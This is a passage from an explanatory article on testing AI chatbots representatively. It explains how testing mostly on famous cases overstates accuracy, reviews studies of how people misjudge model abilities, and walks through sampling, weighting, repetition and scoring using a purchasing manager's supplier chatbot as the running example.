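None of these practices involves testing on famous people, but the teams did have trouble thinking of realistic cases. Thirteen participants struggled to decide how to evaluate their products, and the examples include difficulty imagining what users would ask and testing only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned. A happy-path test for the purchasing manager might give the supplier's full name, correctly spelled, and ask about a certificate already in the database. But her colleagues will sometimes type half a name and ask about a certificate that nobody has filed.

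This is the closest the interviews come to showing that testers prefer easy cases. But van der Maden and colleagues don't report how many teams tested only cases where everything goes as expected, and easy cases aren't necessarily famous.

Test results also rarely led to improvements. Seventeen of the 19 participants struggled to turn their findings into changes to the product, partly because the feedback was vague. One team showed its training chatbot to a young woman who found it patronising, a problem the team had not noticed. The developers could tell from her reaction that something was wrong, but not whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its tone or the length of its replies.

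A precise score can be just as hard to act on. A bad answer may come from the instructions, the model, the search tool or a combination of them, and a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't show which. One participant could not get colleagues to say what they would do if a score was bad. Another described teams that learned of problems late in development and launched the product anyway. The study recommends changing one thing at a time and deciding early how to detect and fix the most likely failures.

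Better test cases would solve only part of the problem for teams like these. If the manager found that her chatbot got a third of ordinary supplier questions wrong, she would know not to rely on it, but she would still have to find out whether the errors came from the model or the database connection.

The participants came from professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so they were probably more interested in evaluation than most people who do the same jobs. They also described their own habits, and nobody observed them at work.

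### Why would a tester choose a famous case?

The most obvious reason people test AI systems on famous examples is that they can check the answers. A manager may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but to check who owns a Slovenian packaging company she would have to search a register or make a phone call. If she can't check an answer, she can judge only whether it sounds plausible, which invented answers usually do.

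Famous cases probably also come to mind first when someone has to think of a question, because people tend to recall subjects they have met often. None of the studies here tests this explanation, although it fits the product teams' difficulty in imagining what users would ask. Public reviewers have a further reason to choose famous cases, because their audience has to be able to follow the test. Far more viewers can judge an answer about Marie Curie than one about a valve maker.

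Testers can mark answers about obscure subjects as long as they know the answers themselves. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a fairly obscure software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, and checked every claim from personal knowledge. Monperrus has no known namesakes, which also made the test easy to mark.

Of the 33 models in the results, 13 made no false statements. Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards, and GPT-4 made seven, including a wrong birth date. Five models each made up a different name for the research group. The same models would probably have made fewer mistakes about Einstein, but Monperrus did not run that comparison.

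The error count favours models that write short replies. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from a model with no errors. Each model wrote only one biography, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 made two in November, which is only weak evidence that the newer model was worse.

The test seems less representative of questions about average people than Monperrus believes, because a researcher with publications and public software projects is much better documented than most people or small firms. A model that passes it could still invent an owner for the packaging company.

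The manager could run a similar test on suppliers she has dealt with for years. She could check the answers almost as quickly as those about Marie Curie, and the test would be much closer to what her colleagues need. The suppliers she knows best may still be larger than most, which is one reason to draw cases from real requests instead.

### What do people infer from one answer?

After seeing some of an AI system's answers, a tester has to judge what they imply about other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this judgment with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

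The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two public benchmarks. The tasks ranged from school and university subjects to law, business and reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those.

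They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the two questions whether a person would revise the estimate. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT would rank the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So people's inferences follow patterns, even if they are sometimes wrong.

BERT's predictions suggest that people infer little from easy successes. On random pairs of questions, the average predicted probability that people would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's opinion of whether the system could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. If the manager reasons this way, a correct answer about Canberra will do little to convince her that the chatbot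 knows her suppliers.

People may misjudge what is easy for a model. Participants who saw Llama 2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a short arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's view of morality but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

Naming a company's owner from memory is much harder for a chatbot than explaining why Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. For a person, the question about the owner is easier, because it only requires looking up a name, while the one about Curie takes some knowledge of science. A manager may therefore treat a good answer about Curie as strong evidence that the chatbot can also name the owner.

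### Can a better model serve people worse?

A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if its failures are harder to predict. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user who sees that the first model is limited to arithmetic gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

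To look for this effect in real models, they took random pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate how confident a person would be about one question after seeing the model's answer to the other. They then compared this confidence with whether the model was right:

- If the model is right, the score is the person's confidence.
- If the model is wrong, the score is α × (1 − confidence).

Here α measures how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The final score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1. α also implies a threshold for how confident someone should be before using the model, α ÷ (1 + α). The threshold is 50% if both kinds of answer matter equally (α = 1) and 99% if a wrong answer matters 99 times as much.

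These are the scores for four of the eight models they tested:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca came first. This is likely because GPT-4 answers the first question correctly more often. That makes people more confident in general, including about questions it will get wrong.

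The reversal is a difference of only 0.013 between the two scores, though, which comes from just 500 pairs of questions and could easily be due to chance. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people would be about questions the model gets wrong. The figures imply that they would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

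Nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues inferred those choices from people's estimated confidence after a single answer. People trying out a model in practice usually see several answers and know which model they are using. The calculus example explains well how a better model could do more harm, but the measurements are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

### Do people expect an AI to be good at everything?

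Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than a person's. In January 2023, 203 online workers in the United States answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores.

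Participants who never saw the real scores expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback reduced this difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the stronger AI players about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human players.

Participants also expected the AI's scores on the four topics to be closely linked. When the weaker AI players did worse than expected overall, participants lowered their estimates for every topic by similar amounts, even though they had been underestimating the AI on maths and video games from the start. They learned something about its strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates for the four topics remained too close together.

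Someone who thinks of an AI as generally good or bad will treat its knowledge of capital cities as evidence that it knows about valve makers. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that one answer usually doesn't change people's expectations about another question. But Kelly and colleagues asked about scores on sets of questions, and most of their participants saw many results. People may ignore a single answer about Canberra and still be impressed by ten correct answers about famous subjects.

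Each AI player in the experiment was a combination of language models, which the researchers chose separately for each topic to match the human players' scores. A single model's abilities may be more closely linked, in which case the participants' expectation was partly reasonable. The experiment also took place two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

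### Do people expect an AI to choose as they would?

People also seem to predict what an AI will do based on what they would do themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) ran an experiment with 300 people in the United States in January 2025. Participants made nine decisions about money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a busy user. They earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

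The decisions had no single right answer. One was how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and another was how many to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them. A third was whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
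|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected GPT-4o to resemble them personally. For each extra token they gave away, their prediction for GPT-4o rose by about a third of a token. Those who had used AI more did not predict more accurately. A later group of 300 people predicted other people's choices much better.

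The participants saw none of GPT-4o's choices before making their predictions, so the experiment measures what people assume before they test a system. It also covers only one older model, which had to answer without reasoning first. For factual questions, He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. The manager would make this mistake if she thought a question about a company's owner must be easy.

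He and colleagues also show mathematically how improving an AI can leave its users worse off. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one, and her usual rule of thumb loses 1 on average. An AI misses the ideal choice by 2.1, but she notices only half of that error. She expects it to lose about 1.10 (1.05 squared), so she doesn't use it.

The developer then reduces the error to 1.9. She now expects a loss of about 0.90, which is better than her rule of thumb, so she lets the AI decide whenever the effort of looking into the matter herself would outweigh that loss. But the AI's real loss is 3.61. The improvement leaves her worse off because the AI is now just good enough for her to trust it.

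Researchers who use language models in place of human participants can make similar assumptions. If a model's answers match people's in one experiment, the researchers may expect a match in related ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that the match may arise because the experiment was in the model's training data. It cites a 2025 review by Anthis and others, which found that only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. The other 52 did not check whether the match would hold for new experiments, though they may not all have used well-known ones.

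## How large can the error be, and how should a test sample be drawn?

A test made mostly of famous cases can overstate a system's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. The error depends on how far the tester's mix of cases differs from what users ask, and on how much better the system does on famous cases. Drawing cases at random from real requests reduces the error, while adding more famous cases does not, so ten random cases can give a better estimate than a thousand famous ones.

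### Working out the bias

Divide the cases into groups by how well known their subjects are. For each group, let

- q = the group's share of the test
- p = the group's share of what users ask
- a = the system's accuracy on that group

On average, the test will show the sum of q × a over all the groups. Accuracy in use is the sum of p × a. Subtracting one from the other gives

overstatement = sum of (q − p) × a

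Statisticians call this kind of error a bias, because it pushes the result in the same direction however often the tester repeats the test.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The purchasing manager's chatbot is right 84% of the time about famous subjects and 60% of the time about obscure ones. Famous subjects make up 90% of her test but only 20% of her colleagues' questions.

- Test: 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 60% = 81.6%
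- Use: 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 60% = 64.8%
- Overstatement: 16.8 points

The chatbot will be wrong 35.2% of the time, almost twice the 18.4% that her test suggests.

With two groups, the overstatement is the difference in shares times the difference in accuracy, or 0.7 × 24 points. It can't exceed the 24-point difference in accuracy, and would reach it only if every subject she tested were famous and every subject her colleagues asked about were obscure.

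The shares p also depend on whether she counts requests or suppliers. Suppose 20 of the firm's 800 suppliers are famous and attract 60% of the questions. The chatbot is right on 74.4% of requests, and her test overstates this by about 7 points. If she wanted the chatbot to fill in a record for every supplier, famous suppliers would make up 2.5% of the work. Its accuracy would be 60.6%, and the same test would overstate it by 21 points.

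The formula assumes that the tested cases in each group are as hard as the ones users bring. A riddle the model has memorized is easier than a new one, and a neatly worded question may be easier than a colleague's hurried one. If the model scored 5 points higher on the manager's questions than on users' questions in both groups, her test would show 86.6%, and the overstatement would grow to 21.8 points.

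### What do measured gaps imply?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of real testers' cases are famous, so the usual size of the bias is unknown. But the accuracy gaps from earlier sections can go into the formula. This table keeps the invented shares, 90% famous in the test and 20% in use:

| Task | Famous subjects | Obscure subjects | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o naming a paper's authors | 64.5% | 0.9% | 45 |
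| GPT-3.5 answering PopQA from memory | 50.3% | 22.7% | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 with the best search tool tested | 52.1% | 41.4% | 7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro recalling Wikipedia facts, with thinking | 95.4% | 78.8% | 12 |
| o3 on everyday questions about causes | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.4 |

(The first row compares the most and least cited papers and gives partial credit for incomplete lists.)

The same skew toward famous examples inflates scores greatly on author lists but hardly at all on everyday reasoning. Someone testing reasoning should therefore worry less about famous names than about famous puzzles, which the system may have memorized.

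### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The bias is zero if the test has the same mix of cases as real use, or if the system is equally accurate on every group. With three or more groups, errors in the mix can also cancel out by luck.

If testers choose harder cases than users bring, the test understates accuracy. With the same invented accuracies, if 10% of test questions but 60% of users' questions were about famous subjects, the test score would be 12 points too low.

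Designers of difficult benchmarks choose hard cases on purpose. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts contributed 2,500 questions, and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). A low score on such a test is partly a result of this selection. The exam's subjects also don't match most people's work. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (The Conversation, 2026) points out that 41% of the questions are mathematics, so a score on the exam is almost no guide to performance in customer service or project management.

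Easy questions can have the same problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) based *Humanity's First Exam* on widely shared social-media posts in which models failed at simple tasks. They wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure was surprising enough to make good gossip. On the 544 questions in the final set, the five best models were still right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They would probably do better on simple questions not selected for tripping up models.

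The direction of the bias can also depend on what the tester counts. In the head-to-tail comparison, GPT-4 gave more correct answers about famous subjects but also more wrong ones, because it often replied "unsure" about obscure subjects. With the 90% and 20% shares, a test would overstate GPT-4's rate of correct answers by 15 points and its rate of wrong answers by 5. A tester who only wanted to avoid false statements would therefore be too pessimistic about the model.

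### Landmark papers and all papers

The author lists let us calculate GPT-4o's score on a paper drawn at random from all those that Zhong and colleagues collected. That score is the average of its results across citation ranges, weighted by each range's share of the papers.

| How the tester chooses papers | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|
| Only papers with more than 4,096 citations | 64.5% |
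| In proportion to citations (rough estimate) | about 10% |
| Similar numbers from most citation ranges | 8.9% |
| At random from all the papers | 2.7% |

(The score is one minus the error score used earlier, so a perfect list gets 100%.)

Testing GPT-4o on the most cited papers alone would overstate its performance by about 62 points. Only 178 of the 1.92 million papers are in that group, so they add less than a hundredth of a point to the representative score. Averaged over the study's three models, false names made up 24% of the answers for the most cited papers and would make up about 95% for papers drawn at random.

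People don't ask about papers at random, so the second row assumes that a paper with twice as many citations attracts twice as many questions. It uses the middle of each range as the typical citation count, and 8,000 for the most cited papers. Under these assumptions, the check on landmark papers would still overstate performance by about 54 points.

The third row is the plain average over Zhong and colleagues' sample, which heavily overrepresents famous papers. This average is more than three times the representative score.

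The 62 points are close to a worst case, since the models could neither search nor decline to answer.

### Would a bigger test help?

A bigger test reduces only the error due to chance. For n random cases, the usual measure of that error is the standard error,

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

and the result will be within about two standard errors of its long-run average 95% of the time. In the manager's example, a test of ten questions has a standard error of about 12 points. With 1,000 questions and the same mix, it falls to 1.2 points. Her result would then nearly always lie between 79% and 84%, and she would be very confident of a figure that is 17 points too high.

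An estimate from ten questions drawn at random from her colleagues' emails would be centered on the right value, with a standard error of 15 points. Its typical error would therefore be slightly smaller than the 16.8-point bias from her famous questions, which would remain even if she asked a million of them.

Ten random questions are still very few. Suppose the chatbot answers all ten correctly. If its true error rate were e, the chance of that would be (1 − e)¹⁰, which is 5% when e is about 26%. A system with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than once in 20 tests, so rates up to about 26% remain plausible. To bring this limit down to 10%, she would need about 30 correct answers in a row. She would need 59 for 5% and about 300 for 1%.

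These limits apply only if she drew the questions at random from real use. The chatbot in the example would get a perfect score on ten random questions only 1.3% of the time, but on nine famous questions and one obscure one about 12% of the time.

### Sampling from real conversations

Test cases taken from real use may still be unrepresentative. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a test called AuthenHallu from one million chatbot conversations held between April and August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed unsafe ones and those with very short or very long questions. They then grouped the rest by topic, dropped the story-writing and coding groups, and sampled 400 conversations from the remaining groups in proportion to each group's size.

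Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%. For maths and number problems the rate was 60%. Ren and colleagues define hallucination broadly, as any reply that conflicts with the facts, the conversation or the user's request. One example is a reply that describes amphetamine to a user who had asked how to make it. Replies that conflicted with the facts made up 19.6% of the total. The chatbots are from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the sampling problems would be the same today.

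The filters removed conversations in which the original collectors had blanked out personal names. This probably removed many questions about private individuals, who are among the most obscure subjects. Ren and colleagues also took the conversations closest to the centre of each topic group instead of drawing them at random, so the sample covers the main topics well but favours the most typical requests on each and leaves out odd ones.

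Errors were also clustered. The 251 hallucinated replies came from only 163 conversations, so in 88 of them both replies contained a hallucination. If errors had been independent, there would have been about 39. Similarly, the manager would learn less from ten questions in one email thread than from ten in different threads. Treating the 800 replies as separate cases gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and allowing for the pairs raises it to about 2.1. Both figures assume a random sample, which this was not.

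### Does it matter where the test runs?

A model can answer differently in a tester's clean session than in a user's own account. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts many times to the same models through a direct connection with no user history, which is how researchers usually run benchmarks.

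Answers varied much more in people's accounts than without a user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history but 35% of the time in the accounts. On one medical benchmark question, each of the four answer options appeared in at least one account. The study's four benchmark questions can't show how much accuracy changes in general, because Wang and colleagues chose questions whose answers already varied. Chat products may also add their own instructions, so users' histories may not explain the whole difference.

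To test more questions, they simulated ten users by adding past conversations or personal profiles to the prompts. On 514 benchmark questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with these additions than in any run without them. The differences were similar to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on one public ranking. They are much smaller than the gaps between famous and obscure subjects, but would matter to someone choosing between two good models. The manager can largely avoid the problem by testing in the product her colleagues will use, with the same settings and database connection.

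### Drawing the sample

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they start, and says test conditions should reflect real use as far as is practical. But it covers choosing and running existing tests, not building new ones, so the manager has to work out the sampling herself.

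She might define the use as "short factual questions from purchasing staff about current suppliers". This excludes drafting contracts, so she shouldn't use the result to decide whether the chatbot can draft them. Next she numbers last quarter's supplier questions and uses a random-number generator to choose among them. If there are no records yet, she can ask a few colleagues to write down their questions for a week. Alternatively, she can draw suppliers at random from the firm's list and pair them with common kinds of question, though this sample would represent the firm's suppliers rather than the requests staff make.

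If she replaced questions whose answers are hard to find, she would bring back the bias, because those questions are mostly about obscure firms. It is better to keep them and report a range. If the chatbot gets 20 of 30 questions right and 4 wrong, and she can't check the other 6, its accuracy on the sample is between 20 ÷ 30 (67%) and 26 ÷ 30 (87%).

### Making sure there are enough obscure cases

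A random sample may contain very few questions about the most obscure suppliers. If the manager wants to know how the chatbot handles these questions, she can include more of them than a random sample would and correct for the excess afterwards.

She should form the groups before seeing any results, using something she can look up, such as whether a firm has a Wikipedia page. Her own sense of which questions are hard is a poor substitute. When NIST analysed 22 models' answers to a difficult science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

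Suppose half the questions in her records concern large, well-documented firms, 40% concern small firms with a website, and 10% concern firms with almost no presence on the web. She tests 40 random questions from each group:

| Group | Share of real questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 50% | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Small firms with a website | 40% | 30 of 40 | 75% |
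| Firms with almost no web presence | 10% | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The weighted estimate multiplies each group's accuracy by its share of real questions, W:

estimate = sum of W × a = 0.5 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% + 0.1 × 45% = 79.5%

Simply counting correct answers would give 84 out of 120, or 70%, which is too low because the most obscure firms make up a third of the test. The standard error is

standard error = √(sum of W² × a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

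where n is the number of questions tested in each group. Here it comes to 3.7 points, so the manager can be fairly confident that accuracy in use is between 72% and 87%.

A random sample of 120 questions would have had almost the same overall standard error, but it would have included only about 12 questions on the most obscure firms. The margin of error for those firms would then have been about 28 points either way, compared with 15 points for the 40 questions here. The results from the extra questions show that her colleagues should check every answer about such firms.

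If the system answers every question in a group correctly, the formula gives that group no uncertainty, which is wrong. The limits for perfect scores apply instead. After 40 correct answers out of 40, an error rate of up to 7% is still plausible.

Forgetting the weights can distort a comparison as well as an average. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compared an automatic judge's ratings of images with those of human annotators. It sampled equal numbers of images from each combination of test condition and judge's score, regardless of how common each combination was. The paper reports that without reweighting, the estimate of the judge's bias for one condition was off by more than 0.38, a large error given that the four annotators' average ratings ranged only from 0.82 to 1.26.

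### Adding new and altered cases

Old emails won't contain every kind of question that matters. The manager can add a few about suppliers the firm signed up last week, because the model's training data can't include their relationship with the firm. She can also reverse a clause in a standard contract and check whether the chatbot's answers reflect the change, or ask about a valve maker that doesn't exist.

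She should score these cases separately. She chose them because they are revealing, so their number doesn't reflect how often such cases come up in real use, and mixing them into the main estimate would create a new bias. If the chatbot failed on three out of five invented suppliers, she would learn that it makes things up, but not how often her colleagues will run into the problem.

### How often should each question be repeated?

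The same system can pass a case on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict on all three attempts. Systems' overall scores were far more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between attempts. One attempt per question may therefore be enough to estimate overall accuracy, but it isn't enough to decide whether the system can handle a particular question.

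Consistency matters most when nobody will check the answers. On the First Exam's simple questions, the five best models' average score fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Part of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. For one of them, the share of question groups it solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved reliably.

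For a fixed budget, new questions usually help more than repeats. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate the variation in scores into differences between questions (B) and inconsistency on the same question (V). With n questions and k attempts at each,

standard error = √((B + V ÷ k) ÷ n)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, with a variance of 0.12 between questions (B) and 0.04 between repeated answers to the same question (V). Asking 40 questions once each gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Asking each of them three times lowers it only to 5.8, while asking 120 different questions once each lowers it to 3.7.

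How to divide a test between repeated runs and new questions depends on the task. In NIST's example, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, scores on the table problems varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the logic task, and adding questions would help more with the table problems.

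### Fixing the scoring rule

The manager should decide what counts as right before she reads any replies, because a fluent answer makes it tempting to grade generously. For example, she might count an outdated company name as wrong if it would end up in a contract. She should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

Even trained people disagree about such marks. Ren and colleagues' three annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether a reply contained a hallucination (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). In the image study, pairs of annotators gave the same rating only 58% of the time. The manager can check whether her rule is clear by having a colleague mark 20 of the replies independently.

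Another model can mark the replies when there are too many for people to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample needs to include obscure firms as well as famous ones, because a marking model that doesn't have the right answer may be less reliable on obscure firms.

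### Keeping some questions back

After the first test, the manager will probably adjust the chatbot's instructions and test it again. If she keeps adjusting until it passes the same 120 questions, the final score will be too high. The same can happen when a developer tunes a model to a public benchmark. She can avoid this by setting half the questions aside at the start and using them only for the final decision. She should also keep them off the web and away from any service that may train on what users type.

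Larger organisations may be able to get help with this from NIST. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that hides its test data from model developers. Researchers and specialists can contribute their own data, and NIST will test leading models on it and send the contributors the results.

### A version for one afternoon

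If the manager doesn't have time for 120 questions, they can use a simple random sample of 30. It needs no weights because it has roughly the right mix of famous and obscure suppliers.

1. Write down what colleagues will use the chatbot for and how often it needs to be right.
2. Let a random-number generator pick 30 questions from different email threads.
3. Look up the answers and write them down before asking the chatbot anything.
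4. Paste each question, in the colleague's own words, into a new conversation in the product that staff will use.
5. Count the right answers, wrong answers, refusals and answers that nobody can check.
6. Ask about three invented suppliers and record those results separately.

If 20 of the 30 answers are right, her estimate is 67%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. That estimate is too rough for choosing between two similar chatbots. But if she needs a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, she can reject this one the same day.

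### What famous examples are still good for

Famous questions are a quick way to find out that something is broken. If the chatbot gets the capital of Australia wrong, the manager doesn't need a random sample to know she should check its settings or instructions. Repeating the same ten questions after each update can also reveal a sudden fault.

Suppose a working chatbot answers such a question correctly 98% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time. The broken chatbot is 40 times as likely to give a wrong answer (80% against 2%). A right answer is also useful evidence, since the working chatbot is about five times as likely to give one.

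Asking for the capital won't help her choose between two working chatbots, one good on small suppliers and one bad, if both answer correctly 98% of the time. She can ask a few famous questions first, fix any problems she finds, and then start on the emails.
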